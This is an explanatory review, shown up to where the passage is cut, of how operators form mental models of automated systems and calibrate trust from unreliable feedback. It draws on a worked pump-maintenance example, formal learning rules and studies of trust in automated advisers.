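# How operators form mental models of automated systems from ambiguous and unreliable feedback

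## What operators need to know about a machine, and how feedback can fail them

Many people work with automated systems whose inner workings they cannot see. Pilots hand most of a flight to an autopilot, plant engineers supervise controllers that adjust valves automatically, and office workers put questions to AI assistants. An operator is a person who supervises, directs or takes advice from such a system. Operators learn about the system largely from feedback, which is any information they receive about what it is doing or how it performed. They use feedback to work out what the system can do, when it fails and why. But feedback is often noisy, wrong, missing, late or ambiguous, so operators can form false beliefs about the system.

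In an invented case, a maintenance planner at a water company looks after twenty pumps. Each week, software reads the sensors on every pump and recommends either overhauling it or running it for another week. Last week it recommended leaving pump 7 alone. The planner did so, and two days later the pump seized and flooded the pump house. This morning the software recommends leaving pump 12 alone. An overhaul would occupy two fitters for a day and take the pump out of service, but a second flood would cost much more. She has to decide whether to follow the advice.

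The planner could settle the matter by checking the software's output against the ground truth, which is the correct answer or the actual state of affairs. Here, the ground truth is the condition of the bearings inside pump 12. She can only see them by opening the pump, and the company bought the software to avoid that expense. So she relies on what she believes about the software, and the flood is only one piece of evidence about it.

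### Mental model, trust, reliance and calibration

The planner's mental model of the software is her set of beliefs about what it does, when it fails and why. She uses this model to predict what the software will do next and to explain what it has just done. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 paper by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa, defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Reliance is the act of using the system's output or leaving a task to it. Lee and See linked beliefs, trust and reliance through a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Calibration is how closely the operator's trust or belief matches what the system can do.

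Each of these can be wrong while the others are more or less right. Suppose the planner thinks the software detects grinding in the bearings by sound, when it actually uses motor current and temperature. Her mental model is wrong, but she may still trust the software about as much as its record deserves and follow its advice when she should. The error does no harm until a temperature sensor breaks. Then her mental model will give her no reason to suspect that the software's advice has become worthless.

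Now suppose that her beliefs are accurate. She knows that the software is right nine times in ten and that this error rate will occasionally result in a seized pump. After spending a night mopping out the pump house, she would still rather not depend on the software. Her trust has fallen below what she believes it deserves. In Lee and See's account, this is possible because trust is an attitude, which is an emotional evaluation of beliefs and not simply a copy of them. Her reliance may still be appropriate if a company rule requires her to follow the recommendation.

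Reliance can also go wrong when trust is well placed. The software recommends an overhaul of pump 3 and she rightly believes it, but both fitters are off sick, so the pump keeps running. Lee and See mention obstacles of this kind. An operator may lack the time to engage a system that she trusts, or engaging it may take more effort than it saves. Anyone who saw only that the pump was still running might conclude that she distrusted the software.

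Calibration depends on both the operator and the machine, so it can fail when only the machine changes. If the supplier installs a new version over the weekend that is right only seven times in ten, the planner's trust, which was well founded on Friday, is too high on Monday because she still believes the software is right nine times in ten. Only that belief is out of date. She still understands what the software is for and which readings it uses, and the recommendation she follows that morning may happen to be correct.

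Lee and See used "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. As an example of overtrust, they described the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of distrust, they described operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. They also pointed out that trust can be right on average but wrong in a particular case. In their terms, trust has high functional specificity when it matches the capability of particular functions of a system, and high temporal specificity when it follows changes in that capability from moment to moment. If a planner trusts the software equally on every pump, her trust has neither kind of specificity, even if it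 fits the software's overall record.

Writers differ on how closely trust depends on an accurate mental model. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), drawing on Muir (1987), wrote that trust begins with a model that lets the operator understand and predict the system. But Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, observed that people commonly assume a machine is perfect before they have seen it do anything. They gave the example of ChatGPT users who trusted its output immediately and only later found that it contained invented references. Muir's order makes sense as an account of how trust comes to be deserved, but trust usually seems to start with the assumption of perfection, so an operator's early errors are likely to be errors of overtrust.

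### How often, in which cases, and why

The planner's mental model has to cover three separate things: the proportion of cases in which the software's output is correct (its reliability), which cases it gets wrong, and why it gets them wrong.

Knowing how often a system is right does not tell an operator when it is right. Suppose that two of the twenty pumps are an old model, and that the software is right every week about the eighteen newer pumps and wrong every week about the two old ones. It is right 90 per cent of the time, and a planner should ignore its advice on the old pumps and follow it on the rest. If the software instead errs at random on one recommendation in ten, whatever the pump, it is still right 90 per cent of the time, but the planner has no reason to single out any pump and can at most spread a few inspections across all of them. The division between the cases that a system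 gets right and those it gets wrong is its error boundary, and a planner who knows only the overall percentage cannot tell which side of it pump 12 is on. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) similarly states that people need an accurate understanding of how reliable an AI system is for a given situation.

Knowing why the software errs matters most when something changes. Two different causes could produce the same record of hits and misses on the old pumps. If the software fails because a fitter mounted their sensors badly, remounting the sensors will fix the fault, and an operator who keeps ignoring the advice on those pumps will miss good recommendations. If it fails because the supplier built it without any data from that pump model, remounting the sensors won't help, and the software will have the same trouble with the next old pump the company buys.

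Lee and See similarly distinguished three kinds of information that support trust. Performance information describes what the automation does, process information describes how it works, and purpose information describes why its designers built it. People also infer one kind from another, such as when they guess how a machine works from a run of results. These guesses can be wrong, but without them operators have little to guide them in situations that the machine's past results do not cover. Lee and See cited research on trust between people, which found that trust tended to be fragile when it had only one basis and more stable when it had several.

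### Where these ideas came from

The idea that people carry a working model of the world in their heads predates automation research. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review, traced it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 of small-scale models of reality, and credited Philip Johnson-Laird with making it a named theory in the early 1980s. By then, engineers who studied how people control machines had used the idea for about twenty years, mostly as an assumption that let them calculate how well a person would perform.

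The two traditions met in the 1980s, which exposed how loosely researchers had been using the term "mental model". In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) found surprisingly few explicit definitions. They warned that if the term meant everything an operator knows, research would conclude only that people have to know something to do their jobs. They defined mental models by function, as the mechanisms by which people describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict what state it will be in next. They admitted that this did not fully separate mental models from knowledge in general, and they expected that researchers would never make an operator's model completely transparent.

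Rouse and Morris reported that Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who wrote on the subject in the same years, described these models as messy, sloppy and incomplete. One of his examples was people who clear a pocket calculator many more times than they need to. The habit works and takes almost no effort, so they have no reason to find out that most of the presses do nothing.

Bainbridge (1983), writing about control-room operators in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers who think operators unreliable try to remove them, then leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. One of these tasks is to monitor a controller that the company installed because it does the job better than the operator. The computer takes more into account and works faster than the operator, so he cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. He has no access to ground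 truth and can only judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is hard to say whose decision should stand when the two disagree.

Bainbridge also wrote that useful knowledge of a process develops only through using that knowledge and getting feedback on whether it works, and that people retain little from classroom instruction without practice. An operator who rarely has to intervene in an automated system therefore has little chance to learn how. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) has since applied her definition of an irony, a solution that makes its problem bigger, to the field of human factors itself.

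Much of the vocabulary that later researchers use for trust comes from Lee and See's 2004 review. Lucas and colleagues have since extended its scheme from industrial machinery to conversational systems. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with autonomous software or robots. They judged the research fragmented, with much of it still focused on older topics such as trust calibration.

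### Five ways in which feedback fails

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) responded to critics who blamed accidents on too much automation. He argued that the fault was equipment that gave its operators too little feedback. Once someone has sent a command to an automated device, he wrote, feedback is the only way to update their mental model of it. This is slightly too strong, since operators also learn about a machine's reputation from colleagues, as Lee and See noted. But those second-hand reports ultimately depend on feedback someone received from the machine, and that feedback can fail in at least five ways.

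**Random outcomes.** Chance can make good advice end badly or bad advice end well. Suppose a forecast gives a 20 per cent chance of rain, and a commuter leaves her umbrella at home and gets soaked. The feedback is accurate, because it did rain, but she can learn almost nothing from it about the forecaster. The 20 per cent figure would be correct if rain fell on one in five of the days given that forecast.

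**Wrong feedback.** Feedback can also be false. For example, a man checks his new thermostat against an old wall thermometer that reads two degrees low, and decides that the thermostat doesn't work. Feedback that is sometimes wrong in this way is unreliable, and it is common in industrial plants. Norman complained about alarms that each monitor a single instrument and sound at a single threshold, because they multiply and are generally unreliable. An operator who judges a controller by such an alarm may blame the controller for a defect in the alarm.

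**Missing feedback.** The user of a spam filter sees the junk that gets through, but he doesn't see the genuine messages it blocks unless he looks for them, so he may think the filter is too lenient when it is too strict. Automation can also hide a failure by correcting for its effects, as Bainbridge warned, and Norman described an airliner on which this happened. The flight engineer noticed the level dropping in a fuel tank that he was not using. The captain then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right, and when the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring from one wing, and the autopilot had been compensating for the lost weight. The position of the wheel had been showing this correction, but nothing drew the crew's attention to it. Norman thought that a human co-pilot holding the wheel would have mentioned that he was having to correct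 more and more.

**Late feedback.** A gardener follows an app's advice on when to prune an apple tree and sees the result at harvest, months later. By then there has been a frost, a dry spell and a change of fertiliser, and she has to work out which of several earlier decisions produced the crop, a problem known as credit assignment. Late feedback can also leave an operator too little time to act. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power while the autopilot held the aircraft steady. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the crew had no time left to find the cause, and the aircraft fell 31,500 feet before they regained control.

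Feedback is ambiguous when it fits more than one explanation. Suppose a driver follows her satellite navigation and arrives forty minutes late. The route may have been poor, an accident may have blocked the road after she set out, or she may have missed a turning. Random outcomes are also ambiguous, because a bad result fits both a bad adviser and bad luck, but feedback with several possible causes would be ambiguous even if chance played no part.

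The same difficulty can arise with a human partner. Norman described the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod, in which the first officer called out that the approach was too low and got no answer. The captain was incapacitated, possibly already dead of a heart attack. But he rarely answered such calls and often flew low, so his silence was as consistent with a normal flight as with an emergency. Investigators accepted that the silence alone would probably not have alerted the first officer, though they thought the steep descent and high airspeed should have concerned him.

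Bainbridge described the case that is hardest on operators, in which their own actions may be causing the problem. Operators who have spent months watching an automatic controller lose some of their skill at manual control. When they have to take over and the process swings away from its target, they cannot easily tell whether something is wrong with the plant or they misjudged their last adjustment. Both are likely, since they would seldom have had to take over if the plant had been running normally.

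## Estimating reliability from noisy outcomes

The planner at the water company wants to know how often the software is right. Suppose that every time a fitter opens a pump, he tells her whether the bearings were worn, and she notes whether the software was right. Each note records only a single success or failure, so a few of them can easily mislead her about the software's true reliability. If that reliability is 90 per cent, she still has about a 41 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure in the first five pumps, and one failure in five would put the software's record at 80 per cent.

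She therefore has to decide how far each new outcome should shift her estimate. Two learning rules set the size of this shift differently. Researchers use both to describe how people learn, and also use the first as a standard for how people should learn.

### Two learning rules

The Beta-Bernoulli rule applies to a system whose reliability is fixed but unknown. The planner begins with a prior belief, p0, which is her best guess before she has seen any outcomes. She also gives that guess a weight, S, equal to the number of outcomes that she would regard as equally good evidence. With p0 at 0.8 and S at 10, she starts as if she had already watched the software succeed eight times and fail twice. After c real successes and f real failures, her estimate becomes

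(S·p0 + c) / (S + c + f)

This estimate is the share of successes among all outcomes, imagined and real. The rule takes its name from the Bernoulli trial, an event with two possible results, and the beta distribution, which can represent how plausible she finds each reliability between 0 and 1. If she revises that distribution by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, its average is the estimate above.

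The larger the weight S, the less each outcome changes her estimate. With S at 10, one failure lowers it from 0.80 to 0.73. The same failure would lower it to 0.79 with S at 100, and to 0.53 with S at 2.

The delta rule requires less memory. The planner keeps only her current estimate, p, and after each outcome she moves it part of the way towards what she has just seen:

p ← p + α(y − p)

Here y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The prediction error, y − p, is the gap between what happened and what she expected. The learning rate, α, is the fraction of that gap by which she adjusts her estimate. If p is 0.8 and α is 0.2, a success raises her estimate by 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, and a failure lowers it by 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16.

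The table below shows how her estimate changes over three successes and two failures, in both orders, with S at 10 and α at 0.2.

| Order and rule | Start | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes first, Beta-Bernoulli | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Successes first, delta rule | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Failures first, Beta-Bernoulli | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
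| Failures first, delta rule | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The Beta-Bernoulli estimate finishes at 0.73 whether the failures come first or last, because it depends only on the total numbers of successes and failures. The delta rule finishes at 0.75 when the failures come first and at 0.57 when they come last. With α at 0.2, the latest outcome makes up 20 per cent of the estimate, and each earlier outcome counts four-fifths as much as the one after it. A learner who uses the delta rule therefore gives late evidence more weight than early evidence, which is called a recency effect.

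Like the delta rule, the Beta-Bernoulli rule moves the estimate by a fraction of the prediction error, but that fraction shrinks as outcomes accumulate. It equals 1/(S + n) at the nth outcome, which in this example is 1/11 for the first pump, 1/15 for the fifth and 1/110 for the hundredth. The longer a planner following this rule uses the software, the less a prediction error of a given size changes her estimate, whereas under the delta rule it would change her estimate as much in her tenth year as on her first day.

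### When the feedback is wrong

Both rules assume that the planner's notes are correct. But suppose the fitter judges the bearings by eye and is wrong one time in five. Let q be the probability that his report is right and r the reliability of the software. Assume for now that he is equally likely to make a mistake whether the software is right or wrong.

A success can then get into the notes in two ways. Either the software was right and the fitter correctly confirmed it, which has probability qr, or the software was wrong and the fitter made the same mistake, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − r). The software therefore appears to succeed at the rate

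qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

If feedback is correct 80 per cent of the time (q = 0.8), software that is right 90 per cent of the time appears to succeed 74 per cent of the time (0.72 + 0.02). Software that is right 60 per cent of the time appears to succeed 56 per cent of the time (0.48 + 0.08). The noisy feedback reduces the gap between them from 30 percentage points to 18.

Rearranging the formula as (1 − q) + (2q − 1)r shows why. Each extra point of true reliability adds only 2q − 1 points of apparent reliability. When q is 0.8, that is 0.6 points, so a 30-point difference in true reliability appears as 18 points. Every system also appears closer to 50 per cent than it is. A perfect system would appear to succeed 80 per cent of the time, and one that was always wrong 20 per cent. If the fitter guessed at random, q would be 0.5, 2q − 1 would be zero, and every product would appear equally reliable.

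More data will not correct this, because one observed rate cannot determine both the software's accuracy and the fitter's. The planner could open ten thousand pumps and become certain that the apparent success rate is 74 per cent, and either learning rule would settle around that figure. But she would see the same rate if the software were 90 per cent accurate and the fitter 80 per cent, if those figures were reversed, or if the software were 74 per cent accurate and the fitter never erred.

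If she knows q, she can estimate the software's reliability by subtracting 1 − q from the apparent rate and dividing by 2q − 1, which here gives (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6, or 0.9. The division magnifies sampling error in the apparent rate, so she would need about six times as many pumps to estimate reliability as precisely as she could with a perfect fitter. A wrong value for q also makes the result wrong. If she thought the fitter was right 90 per cent of the time, she would calculate the software's reliability as 80 per cent.

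The assumption that the fitter's mistakes are independent of the software's may also fail. A fitter who reads the software's recommendation before he opens the pump may tend to see what it predicted. His mistakes would then match the software's, and the software would look more accurate than the formula predicts, perhaps more accurate than it is. The planner could guard against this by having him write down his verdict before he reads the recommendation.

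### How people follow a system that changes

Participants in experiments on estimating reliability usually receive correct feedback, so their job is easier than the planner's. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) asked students to classify vessels on a simulated maritime display with help from an automated adviser. The adviser's reliability changed during the task, and the students were not told when.

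For each vessel, a student used a set of rules to pick one of six classifications and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the adviser's classification and accepted or rejected it. The screen then showed the correct answer beside the student's and the adviser's, and the student used a slider to estimate the probability that the adviser's next classification would be correct.

In the first of two experiments, the adviser's reliability switched between 95 and 55 per cent every 40 vessels for two groups, one starting high and the other low. For a third group, it stayed at 75 per cent. In the second experiment, the adviser was right 90 per cent of the time for the first 40 vessels, then 70, 50 or 30 per cent of the time for the next 40, depending on the group, and 90 per cent again for the last 80. In a companion experiment by the same team, reliability began at 90 or 60 per cent and moved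 to 75 per cent after 40 vessels.

On average, the students' estimates of the adviser's reliability moved towards the true value, but they lagged behind it and did not fully reach it. The adviser's latest success or failure had a large effect on these estimates. Hutchinson and colleagues also found that students who had been through a spell of low reliability gave lower estimates even once the adviser was performing well again. Students were more likely to accept advice when they rated the adviser's reliability above their own, but after such a spell their acceptance followed their estimates less closely.

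In 2024, researchers pooled the three experiments to find out which learning rule best described the 240 students they kept for analysis. They fitted eight models to each student separately and scored the models on how well they matched the students' estimates, with a penalty for complexity. A version of the Beta-Bernoulli rule did poorly because it gives all past outcomes equal weight and so cannot reproduce the large effect of the latest one. The ordinary delta rule did better, but a learning rate high enough to produce the swing after each outcome discounted earlier outcomes too quickly, and a lower rate made the swings too small.

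The best model overall was a two-kernel delta rule, which came first in seven of the eight conditions. In this model, a person runs two delta rules at once from the same starting belief, a fast one with a high learning rate and a slow one with a low learning rate. She normally answers with the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than some threshold, which suggests that the system may have changed.

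Suppose the fast and slow estimates both start at 0.90, with learning rates of 0.5 and 0.05, and the threshold is 0.2. A failure lowers the fast estimate to 0.45 and the slow one to about 0.86. The gap of 0.41 exceeds the threshold, so the operator answers with the fast estimate, 0.45. If the next outcome is a success, the fast estimate rises to 0.73, the gap falls below the threshold, and she answers with the slow estimate, which is still about 0.86. Her answers have dropped and recovered within two outcomes, although her long-run estimate has barely changed. If the failures had continued, the fast estimate would have stayed low and so would her answers.

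The overall result hides large differences between students. One model clearly fitted best for 83 per cent of them, but which model it was varied from student to student. One of the two delta rules fitted best for 26 to 61 per cent of these students, depending on the condition. Others behaved as if they were recalling particular past outcomes, or as if they kept the same estimate until there was enough evidence against it, then changed it abruptly. A model with no learning fitted best for 7 to 47 per cent, and the Beta-Bernoulli rule for at most 9 per cent in any condition. Software meant to predict what its operator believes would therefore have to identify how that operator learns, using only a few outcomes.

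### Whether recency is a mistake

If a system never changes, the recency effect makes poor use of older evidence. If an operator applies the delta rule with α = 0.2 to a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, her estimate will still fluctuate around 90 per cent after thousands of outcomes, typically by about ten percentage points. If she weighted every outcome equally, her estimate would by then be very accurate.

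If a system changes, counting every outcome equally can be much worse than giving recent outcomes more weight. Suppose the planner starts with p0 at 0.8 and S at 10, then sees 90 successes in 100 outcomes, bringing her estimate to 0.89. The supplier now releases an update that is right only half the time. Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, she would need another 110 outcomes, on average, to get halfway from 0.89 to 0.5. Under the delta rule with α at 0.2, she would need three or four. The paper comparing the eight models makes a similar point about an attack on a decision aid. Operators with long experience of good advice would be slow to notice the damage if they gave their old experience full weight.

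In the vessel experiments, the adviser gave a fixed number of correct recommendations in each block of eight or ten vessels. If it was set to be right nine times in a block of ten, it was certain to be right for the rest of the block after its one error. A failure was therefore a reason to expect success on the next vessel, but the students, who did not know about these quotas, lowered their estimates after a failure. This habit made their estimates less accurate from one vessel to the next, but it helped them when the adviser's reliability changed, as it did at some point in seven of the eight conditions.

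It seems fairest to judge an operator's reliance on recent outcomes by what the operator has reason to expect. Someone who supervises a system that depends on the weather, ageing sensors or frequent software updates is right to discount its older record. The planner, who knows the dates of the supplier's updates, could do better than with any single learning rate by reacting strongly in the week after an update and mildly the rest of the time. The two-kernel rule partly achieves this without using the update dates, but it can mistake noise for change, as in the worked example, where one unlucky failure halved the operator's answer.

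Recency also cannot explain why the adviser's poor run had a lasting effect on the students. With α at 0.2, beliefs formed before the last twenty outcomes make up only about 1 per cent of a learner's estimate, so such a learner would soon have forgotten the poor run. A slow second estimate could account for the lasting effect, because a learning rate of 0.02 leaves 45 per cent of the old belief in place after forty outcomes. The students' caution may also have been reasonable, since an adviser that has deteriorated once without warning could do so again. Neither learning rule can represent that possibility.

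Drivers in a simulator regained their trust more completely after a failure. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) studied 40 people with little or no experience of automated driving. The simulated car drove itself along a motorway, and drivers could watch videos but remained responsible for safety. During one drive of about 15 minutes, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane for around 20 seconds. The swerves came early in the drive for half the drivers and late for the rest. An experimenter asked drivers eight times during the drive to rate their trust from 1 to 7.

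The drivers' trust fell immediately after a failure and then recovered fully over time. They watched the road more as soon as the failure began and relaxed as soon as it ended, so their behaviour returned to normal faster than their stated trust. Two short swerves in an otherwise faultless drive are much weaker evidence than poor advice on forty vessels, which may be why the drivers recovered and the students did not. The studies also measured different things, since a driver can trust a car as much as before while thinking it slightly less reliable.

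Ebinger and colleagues found that the timing of a failure made no difference to drivers' trust. They had expected early failures to do more harm, because drivers who knew the system better would find a late failure easier to explain. They suggested that earlier studies may have disagreed about timing because they measured trust differently. Drivers who fill out a questionnaire at the end of a session still have a late failure fresh in their memory, so late failures look worse. Adding up ratings from the whole session makes early failures look worse, because the total includes more of the recovery.

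### Why failures move trust more than successes

Trust tends to fall further after a failure than it rises after a success. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured both changes in 75 people who used an automated aid for a memory test. Earlier studies had found the same asymmetry, but with only one or two failures per session, so it may have arisen because failures were rare. In the 2021 study, the aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, so the least reliable version failed 12 times in 40.

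The participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each and then spent four minutes writing about famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. For each of 40 pairs of pictures, they then chose the one they had seen before, received the aid's recommendation, and chose again. The screen showed whether their final answer was correct, and they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The feedback didn't mention the aid, but participants could work out whether it had been right because each pair had only two pictures.

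Yang and colleagues found that correct recommendations raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and wrong ones lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. They compared cases that differed only in whether the aid was right. When the participant was wrong both before and after the advice, trust fell by 4.2 points if the aid was wrong and rose by 1.6 if it was right. When the participant was right both times, trust fell by 3.7 points if the aid was wrong and rose by 1.2 if it was right.

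An unbiased learner would also lower her estimate of a mostly reliable aid more after a failure than she raised it after a success. If a delta-rule learner's estimate is 0.8 and her learning rate is 0.2, the estimate falls by 0.16 after a failure and rises by 0.04 after a success, because the failure surprises her more. Any estimate that stays around 80 per cent must fall about four times as far after each failure as it rises after each success, since successes are four times as common. In this experiment, the falls were roughly three times the size of the rises. Trust ratings are not probability estimates, so the comparison is loose, but the asymmetry alone does not show a bias against machines that fail. A better test would use an aid that failed as often as it succeeded.

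Two other findings are harder to explain with either learning rule, because both rules depend only on whether the system was right. The first is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. When participants started with the right answer and the aid then gave bad advice, trust fell by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong and by 3.7 if it was right, even though the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. After good advice, trust rose by 1.9 points when the final answer was right and by 1.6 when it was wrong, a difference small enough to be chance. Yang and colleagues suggested that people protect their self-esteem by giving the aid too little credit for a success they owed to it, but they did not test this explanation.

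The second is a contrast effect, in which people judge the aid by comparing it with themselves. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the participant's first answer was wrong and by 1.2 when it was right. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when the participant's first answer was right and by 4.2 when it was wrong, but this second difference was only marginally significant.

One weakness in the evidence for outcome bias is that the participants' own choices determined which cases ended badly. In the cases that ended well, people had rejected the bad advice, perhaps because they already trusted the aid less or remembered the picture more clearly. Even without outcome bias, the delta rule predicts a smaller drop in trust for people whose trust is already low, because they have less of it to lose. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomizing whether the aid's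 mistakes caused harm.

The aid's overall reliability had no detectable effect on how far trust moved after a single outcome, but it clearly affected the final level of trust. After 40 pairs, average trust was 57 with the 70 per cent aid, 74 with the 80 per cent aid and 82 with the 90 per cent aid. People reacted to each failure in much the same way whichever aid they used, but the less reliable aids failed more often.

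### Beliefs that appear not to move

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) directly compares people with the Beta-Bernoulli rule. In the experiment, 240 adults in the United States did three tasks with the same AI assistant, whose answers the experimenters had scripted. The assistant was right 30 per cent of the time about grammatical errors, 60 per cent about travel plans and 90 per cent about questions on pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants answered alone or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then reported how likely the AI was to be right next time.

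To apply the rule, the experimenters needed each participant's prior weight, S. Before each task, they asked participants how likely they thought the AI was to be right, and how likely they would think it was after seeing it get one answer right, or one wrong. A participant who starts at 80 per cent and expects to fall to 73 after one wrong answer has a prior weight of about 10, as in the worked example above. The experiment therefore compared what participants did with what their own stated beliefs implied they should do.

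Participants changed their reports in the right direction, but on average by only about half as much as the rule required. Psychologists call this conservatism. Biswas and colleagues concluded that people take in feedback cautiously, so their estimates approach the AI's true accuracy too slowly.

In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same three researchers, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, reanalysed all 7,200 rounds behind that average and found that 67.3 per cent of the belief reports had not changed from the previous report. The changes were 0.49 of the size the rule required across all reports, and 0.95 among the reports that changed. Few of the reports therefore fit the picture of a person who always makes half the required change.

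Reports were more likely to change after larger surprises. When a report changed, it moved by about 19 per cent of the gap between the earlier belief and the outcome, close to the learning rate of 0.2 in the worked example. Reports changed a little more often in the first three rounds of a task than in later ones.

A participant's belief can change without her report changing. Suppose she follows the Beta-Bernoulli rule exactly, starting from 0.8 with S at 10, but rounds her answers to the nearest ten. Over three successes her belief rises from 80 to just under 85 per cent, and she answers "80" every time. Another participant may not bother to move the slider for a two-point change, or may be tired by the twentieth round and leave it alone. Their reports would look the same as those of someone who had learned nothing, and Biswas and colleagues were careful to claim only that the reports had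 not changed.

The figure of 0.95 needs similar caution because it comes only from rounds in which people chose to change their answers, and these are likely to include the rounds in which their beliefs had shifted most. When someone who rounds to the nearest ten changes her answer, the change also includes earlier shifts in belief that she never reported. So the reanalysis does not show that people learn almost perfectly once something prompts them to learn.

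Some evidence suggests that some of the unchanged reports reflected unchanged beliefs. Participants who never changed a report in all 30 rounds saw outcomes just as surprising as everyone else did. On average, they began and ended each task about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, while the others began equally far away but got to within 21 points. Rounding could hardly hide a correction of that size, though it can hide small changes in belief. Some of the participants who never changed a report may have stopped answering seriously, though the study had already removed anyone who failed its checks.

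The same person could show both the conservatism in this experiment and the strong recency in the vessel experiments. Suppose she has a prior weight of 5 and always closes 6 per cent of the gap between her estimate and the latest outcome. Over the first ten outcomes, the Beta-Bernoulli rule would have her close between 1/6 and 1/15 of the gap each time, so she would seem to learn too slowly. After a hundred outcomes, the rule would have her close less than 1 per cent, so she would seem to overreact to recent events. The AI's users saw ten outcomes in each task, while the students saw at least 120. Other differences between the experiments may matter too, but it is hard to judge whether people learn too slowly or too fast without knowing how many outcomes they had seen.

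Participants in the original study also carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Those who ended a task with an estimate ten points higher than another participant's tended to start the next about three points higher. After accounting for that final estimate, the AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task did not improve the prediction. The researchers treated resetting beliefs completely between tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict. Participants could not know that the AI's accuracy had been set separately for each task, and someone who had just watched it get seven out of ten grammar questions wrong had some reason to doubt its travel plans. Still, no single estimate would have been accurate for every task. A constant estimate of 60 per cent would have been correct for the travel plans but off by 30 points on each of the other two tasks.

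## Learning in which cases the machine fails

Knowing which pumps the software gets wrong can be worth more to the planner than a precise estimate of how often it is right.

### Why an average is not enough

Suppose again that the software is right about all eighteen newer pumps and wrong about both old ones, so it is right 90 per cent of the time. A fitter can inspect any pump for £400 and find out for certain what it needs. The planner saves £400 each time she follows a correct recommendation without an inspection, but each wrong one she follows leaves her £1,600 worse off than if she had paid for the inspection.

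If she follows all twenty recommendations, she saves £7,200 on the newer pumps and loses £3,200 on the old ones, a net saving of £4,000. If she knows that the software fails on old pumps, she can have those two inspected, follow the other recommendations and keep the £7,200. But if the errors occur at random, she can't do better than £4,000, however precisely she knows the software's reliability. The table repeats the calculation for software that is right more often or less often.

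| Reliability | Saving if errors are random | Saving if errors fall on a known kind of pump |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | £6,000 | £7,600 |
| 90 per cent | £4,000 | £7,200 |
| 80 per cent | £0 | £6,400 |

At these prices, software that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth more to a planner who knows which cases it gets wrong than software that is right 95 per cent of the time but fails unpredictably.

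### What makes an error boundary hard to learn

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, expressed the error boundary as a function, f, that takes a case and the machine's answer and returns "true" if the answer is correct and "false" otherwise. They distinguished it from the decision boundary, which separates cases that get different answers. The water company's software has a decision boundary between pumps to overhaul and pumps to leave alone, and its error boundary can separate correct from incorrect answers within each group.

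An operator's mental model of the error boundary predicts whether the machine will be right, based on the features the operator can see. The machine may use different features. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take his medicine, a fact missing from the patient's electronic record, while the software has test results that the doctor hasn't seen.

They expected three things to affect how easily people learn an error boundary. One is parsimony, or how simply someone could state the boundary. "The software fails on older patients with high blood pressure" is a single condition that joins two features. "It fails on older patients with high blood pressure and on younger patients with low blood pressure" is less parsimonious because it needs two conditions.

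Error boundaries also vary in stochasticity, the extent to which errors depart from the rule. If software fails on every young patient with low blood pressure and on nobody else, its error boundary is not stochastic. If it gets one in ten of those patients right, the boundary is slightly stochastic. A boundary can be stochastic because the outcome is partly random, because the software's designers accepted some errors near the boundary to keep their model simple, or because the operator cannot see a feature that matters. For example, a perfectly regular fault looks random to a planner who doesn't know which pumps have badly mounted sensors.

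The last is dimensionality, the number of features that describe each case. If each feature has two possible values, three features allow 12 rules of the form "small and red", and ten features allow 180. The operator has to find the right one.

### The assembly-line experiments

To test these ideas, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, inspected objects on an assembly line. For each object, an AI system called Marvin recommended whether to label it defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button that supplied the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The game assigned defects at random, so workers could not learn to do the job themselves and could earn a high score only by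 learning when Marvin failed.

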